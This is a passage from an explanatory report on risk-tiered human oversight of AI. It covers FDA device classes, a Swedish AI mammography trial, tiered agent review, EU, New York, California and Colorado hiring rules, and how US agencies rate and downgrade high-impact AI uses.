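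The FDA put the device in Class II, its middle risk class. Because the device is autonomous, the FDA also set special requirements for clinical testing and user training.

*FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials, in which researchers plan the study before following patients. Researchers had evaluated only three devices on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Even the eye test's main trial measured accuracy, not whether more patients kept their sight.

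### The FDA's proposed grid for generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to fit into a tier because one product can answer many kinds of question. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it (FDA, 2026). According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the columns of the FDA's suggested grid run from giving information to acting autonomously, and the rows run from limited to severe consequences. The 2014 grid was similar, but its columns did not extend to autonomous software.

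Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid does not specify how much evidence each region requires or how the regions relate to the three existing device classes, so a manufacturer could place its product on the grid and still not know what to do next. FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion only, not draft guidance.

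Groups representing healthcare providers responded by asking the FDA to hold developers, not doctors, responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their request complicates the case for giving a product a lower risk tier because a doctor checks its output. That approach makes the doctor more responsible for the product's mistakes, possibly without the information or time to find them.

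### One radiologist or two

The grids rate products, but a hospital can also rate each case and give more human attention to the riskier ones. The best evidence on this approach comes from a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The trial randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

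A missed cancer is about equally serious whatever the score, so the tiers depend entirely on likelihood. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and 50 of them are among the 1,000 women with the top score. The first radiologist misses 20% of cancers, and a second would find half of those. The second radiologist would then find 5 more cancers in reading the 1,000 women with the top score, and 1 more in reading the other 9,000.

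| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, according to an earlier report on the trial by Hernström and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). The specificity means that about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm in each group.

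The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, because these include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the result met that test.

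The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the group screened without AI, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, particularly among the cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue (68 with AI and 45 without). Longer follow-up would help to distinguish cancers found earlier from those that would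 never have caused harm.

The trial is good evidence that a screening programme using this package can remove the second radiologist from most low-scoring mammograms without a large increase in missed cancers. It cannot show how much the tiers contributed, because the AI's marks on the images may have helped radiologists find cancers they would otherwise have overlooked, and a score of 10 may have made them look harder. Researchers could separate these effects by adding a group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's marks.

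The trial also does not show that the AI could clear low-scoring mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Without an AI-only group, it could not test for what Gaube and colleagues call "synergy", in which people and AI together perform better than either alone. It showed only that the combination performed well compared with two radiologists. All the women attended screening in one part of Sweden, where fairly experienced radiologists used one AI product. A less experienced radiologist might rely more on a score of 2 and look less carefully.

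Reading time may not fall as much as the number of readings, because difficult cases make up a larger share of the readings that remain. A hospital that cut its radiologists' hours by 44% could leave them too little time for the scans that matter most.

### AI reviewers in tiers

In the Swedish trial AI decided how many people should review a case. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, used AI for most of the review as well. They built a team of AI agents modelled on a hospital hierarchy, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. The system handles a medical question in five steps:

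1. A recruiting agent decides which kinds of expertise the case needs.
2. A routing agent assigns the recruited agents to three tiers and sends the case to a starting point.
3. Each agent rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, states its confidence, gives its reasoning and recommends whether to escalate the case.
4. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, or the tier agrees on it, the case goes to the next tier, which can accept it or send it back with feedback.
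5. A final agent combines the opinions into one assessment.

The system can also request review by a human clinician. It often did so when the agents had rated the risk as high or critical and their confidence scores were above 0.9. This is sensible because if the system requested review only when confidence was low, clinicians would never review the mistakes it made with high confidence.

The researchers compared the tiered system with ten other arrangements on five sets of test questions, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. On medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), it was right 62.0% of the time, against 57.1% for the next best. It also came first on the other four sets, but on three of them its lead was smaller than the variation reported for its closest rival. When each rival could use the best for it of three models, the tiered system led on four of the five sets.

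In tests of different designs, the tiered system was over 3.2% safer than versions with a single fixed tier. Removing the first tier did more damage than removing either of the others, and results improved by over 2% when the most capable models worked in the early tiers. Hospitals usually do the reverse and put their most experienced people at the top. The first tier probably matters so much because the higher tiers never see a dangerous case that it fails to pass on. The system also recruits all its agents at the beginning, so if it leaves out a cardiologist, no later tier can call one in.

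In a separate test with clinicians, expert feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, which still left four in ten answers wrong. Newer models would probably score higher, so the comparison between designs matters more than the scores.

The study used test questions, not patients. A mistaken low rating would matter more in this system than in the Swedish trial, where a radiologist still looked at mammograms that got misleadingly low scores. If the agents underrate a patient's symptoms, the case may never reach a person.

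## Risk tiers in hiring and employment

Hiring software can determine which applicants a person reviews, much as the ranking of claims does at the benefits office. Lawmakers in this field mostly divide tools into just two tiers, those that carry special duties and those that don't. In the United States, a tool's tier often depends on how the recruiter uses its output.

### Six uses and their stakes

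Employers use AI for tasks with very different stakes. The last column of the table follows the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act.

| Use | What a mistake can do | Can anyone undo it? | Tier in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling interviews | Give an applicant an inconvenient time | Usually, by rebooking | Exempt |
| Drafting job advertisements | Put off suitable people with a needless requirement | Only until they decide not to apply | Exempt if a recruiter sets the requirements, high-risk if the AI does |
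| Ranking applicants | Place a suitable person far down the list | Only if someone reads that far | High-risk |
| Rejecting applicants | Cost someone the job | Until another person gets it | High-risk |
| Setting pay | Underpay a worker, perhaps for years | With back pay, if the worker finds out | High-risk |
| Dismissal | Cost someone their income | Slowly, and often only through a court | High-risk |

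Even a program in the lowest-stakes tier can cause serious harm. The scheduling program in the Commission's example, which the guidelines call purely logistical, also passes on requests for a sign language interpreter. If it lost such a request, a deaf applicant could fail the interview.

Ranking candidates is the most disputed use, because it does not in itself mean rejecting any of them. A recruiter can always read further down the list, and the rules differ on how much that possibility should count.

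### The EU's employment examples

The AI Act's high-risk list covers AI for recruiting or selecting people and AI for managing them once hired. The European Commission justifies including hiring by noting that recruitment is the main way into the labour market and that employers know far more than applicants about the job and the market. The duties for both uses start in December 2027.

In the Commission's main example, a tool compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and gives recruiters a list such as the "top 5 candidates". The recruiters may override the list, but the tool is still high-risk because they use its scores as their primary input. A tool that searches social media and job boards for possible candidates is high-risk too, even though the people it leaves out never applied.

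A program that turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job advertisement performs a narrow procedural task, so Article 6(3) exempts it from the high-risk category. If the program works out the qualifications itself, it is high-risk. This distinction is sensible because a program that learned from past vacancies might add a degree requirement that the job doesn't need, which would discourage people without degrees from applying.

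Software that targets job advertisements at particular people is high-risk whenever it profiles them. Posting a nursing vacancy on a nursing website, where every visitor can see it, is not on the high-risk list.

Several routine tools are exempt, including ones that confirm a lawyer's bar membership, acknowledge applications or organise CVs in a database that recruiters can search. The database is the closest to the boundary, because it would be ranking candidates if its search sorted results by how well each person fitted the job. Tools that applicants control, such as one that improves a CV, are outside the list, although they can affect who gets an interview.

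The guidelines broadly define what counts as a decision in managing workers. The definition includes failing to promote someone, as well as cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the AI's output. Decisions about pay, working hours, leave, promotion and dismissal all count. So does assigning work based on people's behaviour, for example by withholding delivery slots from couriers who respond slowly. Permanently suspending a driver's platform account has the same effect as dismissal, and the Commission treats it as such.

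Minor daily arrangements, such as the timing of lunch within a shift, do not count. A program that only reminds a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end is also exempt, because the contract itself ends the job. But if the AI drives the decision not to renew, the Commission treats that as a termination.

The Act also has a stricter tier for employers, since it bans AI that infers workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

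### How US rules decide what they cover

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on a score, ranking or similar output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

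An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify applicants.

Regulations from California's privacy agency, which apply to employers' existing tools from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. A tool substantially replaces it when the business uses the output without human involvement. A recruiter's involvement counts only if the recruiter knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The employment discrimination rules of the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, are much broader and cover software that makes a decision or "facilitates"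 a human one.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have regulated all "high risk" AI systems, but in May 2026, before the act took effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops the risk tier. The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers only technology used in consequential decisions and removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

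For the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* to apply, the technology must "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law excludes routine scheduling, as the EU does. It also excludes advertising, whereas the EU puts targeted job advertisements in its high-risk tier.

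In Colorado, human review comes after the decision. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must explain what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for a review by a trained person who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The employer must provide this review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

The differences show up clearly with a single product. Suppose a supermarket chain receives 1,000 applications for a trainee manager's job, and a program gives each one a score and ranks them. The chain could use the ranking in three ways:

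- **Cut-off:** the recruiter reads only the top 50 applications.
- **Weighting:** the recruiter reads everything, and the final mark is 30% the program's score, 40% the recruiter's rating and 30% a skills test.
- **Reading order:** the recruiter reads and rates all 1,000 applications, starting at the top of the ranking.

| | Cut-off | Weighting | Reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
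| New York City | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| California, privacy rules | Covered, at least for the 950 unread applications | Not covered if the recruiter's involvement is real | Not covered on the same condition |
| California, civil rights rules | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Arguable, since the order may not affect the outcome |

The EU classification stays the same because it depends on the purpose for which the provider sells the program. In New York, the chain can take the same program outside the law by changing the weight it gives the score. If it gave the score 34% of the weight and the other two criteria 33% each, the law would apply.

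A score's official weight can also be a misleading guide to its influence, which depends partly on how much the score varies between applicants. Suppose the recruiter's rating counts for 40% of the final mark, and the program's score and the test result count for 30% each. The program's scores run from 20 to 100, the test results fall between 60 and 80, and the recruiter rates nearly everyone between 70 and 80. The program then moves an applicant's final mark by up to 24 points, the test by up to 6 and the recruiter usually by no more than 4.

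### Low compliance in New York

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement of Local Law 144 began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

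The students found no audit for the other 373 employers, but nobody can tell from outside whether those employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that their tool was not covered. Others may not have heard of the law, may have been waiting for an auditor, may have paid for an audit and kept the result private, or may have posted it where the students didn't find it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

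The study is good evidence that applicants will rarely find an audit, but it cannot establish the compliance rate because the number of employers the law covers is unknown. If none of the 373 used a covered tool, every covered employer complied. If 73 of them did, the compliance rate was about 20%, and if all of them did, it was about 5%.

Much of this uncertainty comes from making the classification depend on the human's role. Two employers can use the same software and have different legal duties because one gives the software's score more weight, and applicants can't see how much weight either employer gives it. Employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). *Null Compliance* reports that 26 employers replied to written inquiries, and 23 of them said the law did not apply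 to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

Employers also have a reason to prefer that answer. A bias audit reports impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. If a program advances 20% of men and 14% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice needs investigating. An employer that publishes 0.7 may give evidence to someone who wants to sue it. Risking the city's fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day could cost less than a lawsuit.

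The published audits fit this explanation, and they probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

New York's state comptroller later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which the comptroller published in December 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls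 never reached the department.

Misdirected calls matter a lot because DCWP relied on complaints to find violations. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so few have grounds to complain. DCWP has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations should help more than another check of company websites, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the ranking can see how much it influences the hiring decision.

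### X0PA's two checkpoints

X0PA sells employers AI agents that carry out parts of recruitment. In IMDA's case study, the company says its software should support human decisions in recruitment, not replace them. It keeps human checkpoints at important stages such as shortlisting and final selection, so a recruiter or hiring manager makes the most consequential decisions.

X0PA tries to give these people enough information to disagree with the software. They see each candidate's matching score and the reasons for the ranking, which they can override. Their training covers the mistakes the agents are likely to make. An agent may misread an unusual career or produce a less confident evaluation of someone with little recorded work history. The agents that conduct interviews may miss context, such as a candidate's way of communicating.

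The training is useful only if the recruiter sees the candidates whom the agent has misjudged. Suppose an applicant spent ten years running a family restaurant, and the agent ranks her 600th because it finds no familiar job titles. A recruiter who looks through all the applications before settling the shortlist might recognise her experience, but one who only approves or strikes out the names at the top will not see her application. Both recruiters could describe their work as a human checkpoint at shortlisting.

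X0PA can use recruiters' overrides to improve the software, but this feedback has a similar gap. Recruiters mostly override rankings of people they have looked at, so the overrides would provide much more information about candidates the software rated too highly than about those it rated too low. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse.

### The applicants nobody reads

Suppose 100 of the supermarket chain's 1,000 applicants are well suited to the job, and the program puts 30 of them in its top 50. The recruiter reads those 50 applications carefully and correctly turns down the 20 applicants who are unsuitable. The other 70 suitable applicants are among the 950 whose applications nobody opens.

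The chain would probably say that it keeps a human in the loop, which is true for the people it hires, but the process is human-out-of-the-loop for the 950. The recruiter catches none of the wrongful rejections among them, and more training or attention would not change that. In the European Commission's example of background checks, an employer may exclude applicants marked "high risk" before a caseworker opens their files, even though human review is formally part of the process.

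A single mistaken rejection may do limited harm. With one vacancy, 99 of the 100 suitable applicants will be turned down however well the chain chooses, and most will apply elsewhere. The harm grows when many employers use the same program. If 20 recruiters worked independently and each had a 20% chance of shortlisting the restaurant manager, there would be about a 1% chance that all 20 would pass her over. If all 20 employers use a program that misreads her career in the same way, she may never get an interview. A rater who looked at only one employer's use of the program would miss this.

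The recruiter could remedy this fairly quickly by reading a random sample of the low-ranked applications. A sample of 100 from the 950 would include about seven suitable applicants on average, enough to show that the cut-off is discarding good people. At three minutes each, reading the sample would take five hours, compared with more than 47 for all 950. Random sampling works much better here than in a search for money laundering, because wrongful rejections are far more common than laundered payments. The chain should mix the sample with the top 50 and hide the scores, since recruiters in experiments have tended to follow an AI's recommendations even when those recommendations were biased.

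New York's legally required audits compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, so they could miss a program that gives lower scores to everyone with a career break or a disability. Colorado's right to a human review could help the restaurant manager, but she would have to ask for it, and the job might be filled by then.

### The case for automated screening

Employers didn't read every application carefully before they had AI. Reading 1,000 applications at three minutes each takes 50 hours. A recruiter without software might read only the first 50 to arrive. If the 100 suitable applicants applied at random times, the recruiter would read about five of their applications and leave about 95 unread. The program's top 50 included 30 suitable applications, which left 70 unread.

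Software can also be more consistent than a recruiter, who may judge the 900th application more harshly than the first, or prefer people from a familiar university on some days and not others. A fixed scoring program applies the same criteria to every application. An employer can test the program by submitting the same application under different names thousands of times, which it could hardly do with its own staff. But a consistent mistake affects every applicant of the same kind.

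Human recruiters have well-documented biases. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. This is strong evidence against treating a human decision as the safe alternative. But a program that learns from those recruiters' past choices can learn the same preference, so the study doesn't show that software is fairer.

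There is also evidence that overriding a program can make hiring worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. People hired with the test stayed in the job about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner, which suggests that many of their overrides were mistakes. The researchers also examined output per hour at some of the firms and found no evidence that the overrides brought in more productive workers.

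An employer should be careful about applying this result to résumé rankings. The test measured applicants directly, whereas a résumé program infers their abilities from what they write about themselves. The firms could also observe only the people they hired, so the results cannot show how many good workers the firms rejected because of the test.

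## Do raters agree, and do they rate honestly?

Rating the stakes before choosing the level of oversight is useful only if raters agree and rate honestly. If two raters would put the same hiring program in different tiers, its oversight depends on who rates it. Rating first also makes little difference if raters pick a tier based on the duties that come with it. For example, an official who wants to avoid months of testing can choose a low tier before anyone discusses human oversight.

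Including the human's role in the classification still requires sound ratings, and it adds another judgement that raters can get wrong or distort. If each action is rated as an agent takes it, software does most of the rating. Software doesn't benefit from a low tier, but it can still misjudge the risk.

### Agreement between raters

The earliest study mainly shows how often raters are unsure. In March 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, the German organisation appliedAI used the drafts to classify 106 business uses of AI. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and called the other 40% unclear. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, where a wrong rating could do a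 lot of harm. The final Act and the Commission's draft guidelines have probably settled some of them.

A much larger study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covers 628 German AI startups. Five language models read descriptions based on each company's public material and voted on its risk tier. Two human reviewers then checked every result and overruled the models where they disagreed. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups, often because the tier depended on how customers would use the product. For example, one company's battery-monitoring software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function.

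For the other 559 startups, the models' tier matched the reviewers' final tier in 501 cases, or 89.6%.

| Reviewers' final tier | Models chose high-risk | Models chose transparency duties | Models chose low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

The reviewers moved 55 startups down from the models' high-risk tier and moved none up into it. But they saw the models' answer before giving their own, so a reviewer who was unsure could accept it. The 89.6% agreement therefore probably overstates how often the reviewers and the models would have agreed independently. The institute chose this lighter method because it wanted a rough map of the market. It does not report how often the two reviewers disagreed with each other.

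Raw agreement can also look impressive when most systems belong in one tier. If two raters each called 10% of systems high-risk by drawing lots, they would still agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore often use kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters who chose at random would have a kappa of 0, and raters who always agreed would have a kappa of 1. The startup table gives a kappa of about 0.84, which would be very good if the reviewers had worked blind.

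The institute also concluded that high-risk AI is more common than the European Commission had expected, because it rated a quarter of the startups high-risk and the Commission had forecast 5% to 15% of applications. The two figures may be consistent, because the institute rated each startup by its riskiest use and the startups had about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and spread at random, about a quarter of the startups would have at least one high-risk use.

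Language models do fairly well at rating written scenarios with a known answer. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an AI system recognised 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. Limited and minimal risk were harder to tell apart because the Act defines them less clearly. Real products are probably harder to rate because their descriptions aren't written to fit a tier.

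*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of a large company who used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment. Answering it requires detailed knowledge of up to 20 laws. In the observed sessions, several people misread the questions on banned practices. They considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what it was for, and often chose the wrong tier as a result. The study doesn't report how often raters agreed.

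Two other studies measured agreement on related tasks. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into categories. Agreement scores for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. The raters agreed most about duties to keep documents (a kappa of 0.73 for all four raters) and least about which requirements concern risks specific to AI, which takes more judgement. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) compares five experts' risk-level classifications with a program's, but only for two systems.

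These studies suggest that clear cases are fairly easy to rate and that raters struggle when the tier depends on context or on other laws. But none of the studies had several people independently rate the same large set of AI systems, so they can't show how often two competent people would choose different tiers. That rate matters because whenever two raters disagree, at least one is wrong. If they disagreed on 20% of systems, their average error rate would be at least 10%.

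### Who gains from a low tier

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the companies that sell or use AI classify their own systems under the Act. A low tier can save them a lot of money. The appliedAI Institute cites a study for the Commission that estimated a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one product. New York employers similarly decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covers them.

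US federal agencies offer better evidence on incentives because they publish their ratings and sometimes change them in public. The White House budget office, OMB, set the rules in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to credit, employment or government services. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, monitor its effects, train staff and offer appeals, among other duties. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using it.

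Federal agencies rated 445 AI uses as high-impact in 2025, or 12.3% of the total, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). In 2024 they put 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the equivalent tier. The Department of Veterans Affairs has the most high-impact uses, and the share of uses rated high-impact varies widely between agencies, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Readers can therefore infer little from the total about how any one agency rates its uses.

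Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those in the upper tier in 2024, 175 stayed there and 32 moved down, while only eight uses moved up. Self-interested raters would produce this pattern, but honest raters applying the new definition would also have moved some uses down, because the 2024 rules covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome even if it was not a principal basis for it.

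Under the principal-basis test, the rating depends partly on the human's role, and agencies cited this test for more than half of the downgrades. They also listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be, about one for every four high-impact uses. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules, told FedScoop that the test may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler thinks it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is a principal basis for one.

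Several agencies changed their entries around the April deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*:

- The Department of Energy moved its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, out of the tier.
- The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.
- Veterans Affairs documented safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses, but it retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them.

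Agencies could instead have waived a requirement and reported the waiver, but hardly any did. The Department of Energy listed one, for a document search tool that it did not rate as high-impact. Under the previous rules, OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. To waive a requirement, an agency must state that complying would seriously impede a critical operation. If nobody insists on a reason for a lower tier, an official short of time will find choosing that tier easier than justifying a waiver.

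The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline and updated its list in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department's border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the description of the app's safeguards. The department did justify downgrading a visa database, saying that its output was not a principal basis for any decision. It also raised one airport security tool to high-impact. Outsiders cannot tell whether the unexplained downgrade was correct.

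Auditors have found missing ratings more often than false ones. For *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), the Department of Agriculture's inspector general picked eight AI uses that looked high-impact and asked for the reviews behind their ratings. The department had not performed or documented those reviews as required. Because the inspectors chose the eight deliberately, the result does not show how common the problem is among the department's 82 uses.

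The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses when it listed its AI, according to FedScoop. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general called for better classification in September. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the tax agency (IRS) left tools bought to help build criminal cases off its list of AI uses. A use that is missing from the list cannot get a tier. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that a later audit found the IRS had still not assessed the risks of some uses.

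Central offices can also push agencies toward a low tier. In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). The EU puts software that ranks applicants in its high-risk tier. Central advice like this may well make agencies' ratings agree even if the shared rating is wrong.

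### Rating too high

Fear of blame, by contrast, pushes risk ratings up. An official who underrates a dangerous tool may have to explain a disaster, but is unlikely to be investigated for overrating a harmless one. Gil Gasiola points out that a company that misclassifies its AI under the Act risks either penalties or the cost of following rules that did not apply to it. A cautious company may prefer to risk the extra cost.

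The Department of Energy may have been correcting an earlier mistake when it moved Copilot to a lower risk tier. The timing looks suspicious, but the new tier is plausible because an assistant that summarises meetings is not normally the basis for decisions about anyone's rights. It would be less plausible if staff used Copilot to rank job applicants.

Overrating risk can leave reviewers with too little time for the cases that need attention. The language models in the startup study rated 49 of 270 low-risk startups (18%) as high-risk. Suppose a benefits agency's rating program overrated individual decisions at the same rate. The agency makes 10,000 decisions a day, 200 of them high-stakes, and the program flags all 200. It also flags 18% of the other 9,800, which adds 1,764 low-stakes cases. The review queue is now almost ten times as long, and about 90% of it is low-stakes. Staff who could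 have spent ten minutes on each high-stakes case now have about one minute per case.

A missed high-risk case can still do far more harm than an unnecessary review, so a rater should usually accept some overrating. But a program that put every decision in the top tier would miss no high-risk cases and give the agency no help in directing its attention. The agency has to count both underrated and overrated cases to know how much overrating it is accepting.

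### Ratings that go out of date

A correct rating can become wrong when the software is put to a new use or starts using new data. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of software that predicts when machines need maintenance, which may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk on wind turbines that supply the grid. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may also be low-risk, but could become high-risk if it starts using employees' personal characteristics.

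New users can have the same effect. A program that answers legal questions for trained caseworkers becomes riskier when the agency opens it to the public, who are less likely to notice a wrong answer. Wider permissions can also have this effect, as with the retailer's higher refund limit, and the person who did the rating may never hear about such a small settings change.

Annual reviews leave such changes unexamined for six months on average. If one tool in five changed enough each year to need a new tier, about 10% of the ratings would be out of date at any time. The Department of Agriculture asks its staff to report their AI once a year, but the inspector general wants it to update the list continuously. The department has promised a checklist for every technology purchase, which should catch new products but is likely to miss new uses of old ones.

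Delays can be much longer. GAO found that 11 of the IRS's AI uses took one to two years or more to reach its internal list. One of them, which looks for possible insider threats among users of the agency's systems, began in November 2022 and was added to the list in June 2025. At Homeland Security, a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use for about a year before the public list showed it as deployed.

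### What could improve the ratings

Worked examples help people who are honestly confused. Users of Schnitzer and colleagues' questionnaire opened definitions and examples more often than any other help. Only six of the 67 users clicked for an expert's contact details, although as a group they rated access to an expert very highly. The study did not test whether examples made the ratings more accurate. The Commission's draft guidelines offer many examples, but they appeared more than three months after their deadline, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). Examples also do little to stop a company from deliberately describing its product so that it resembles an exempt one.

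Publishing the ratings has exposed some questionable changes. Outsiders noticed Homeland Security's deleted safeguards by comparing the new list with the old one. National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* suggests giving the Treasury's list a visible edit history, which would make such comparisons easier. But agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research, which together made up 65 of the IRS's 126 uses in June 2025. Canada's published assessments also show that a score is hard to check without its reasoning.

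Raters can also use published ratings as examples. The *Risk Classification Database* (2024) from appliedAI Institute for Europe contains 641 classified systems. Its classifications don't account for the exemptions in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, so a company that copied one could place its own system in too high a tier.

Independent raters have less to gain from a low tier, but they often know less about the system. The startup study's reviewers had no stake in the companies' tiers, but they could not classify 69 of the companies from public descriptions. IRS policy lets senior officials override a finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. These officials can demand details that outsiders lack, but they still work for the agency that wants to use the tool. A count of their overrides would help show whether they use this power.

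A default-high rule puts a doubtful case in the upper tier until someone justifies a lower one. Canada's questionnaire does the reverse when a department doesn't know an answer, and the startup study's voting program chose the lower tier in a tie. The US presumption of high impact is a default-high rule, but the border agency's unexplained downgrade shows that such a rule achieves little if nobody enforces the requirement to give a reason. Requiring a written reason and a second signature would strengthen the rule but also produce more overrating, so the stricter version suits a small number of serious uses better than every office tool.

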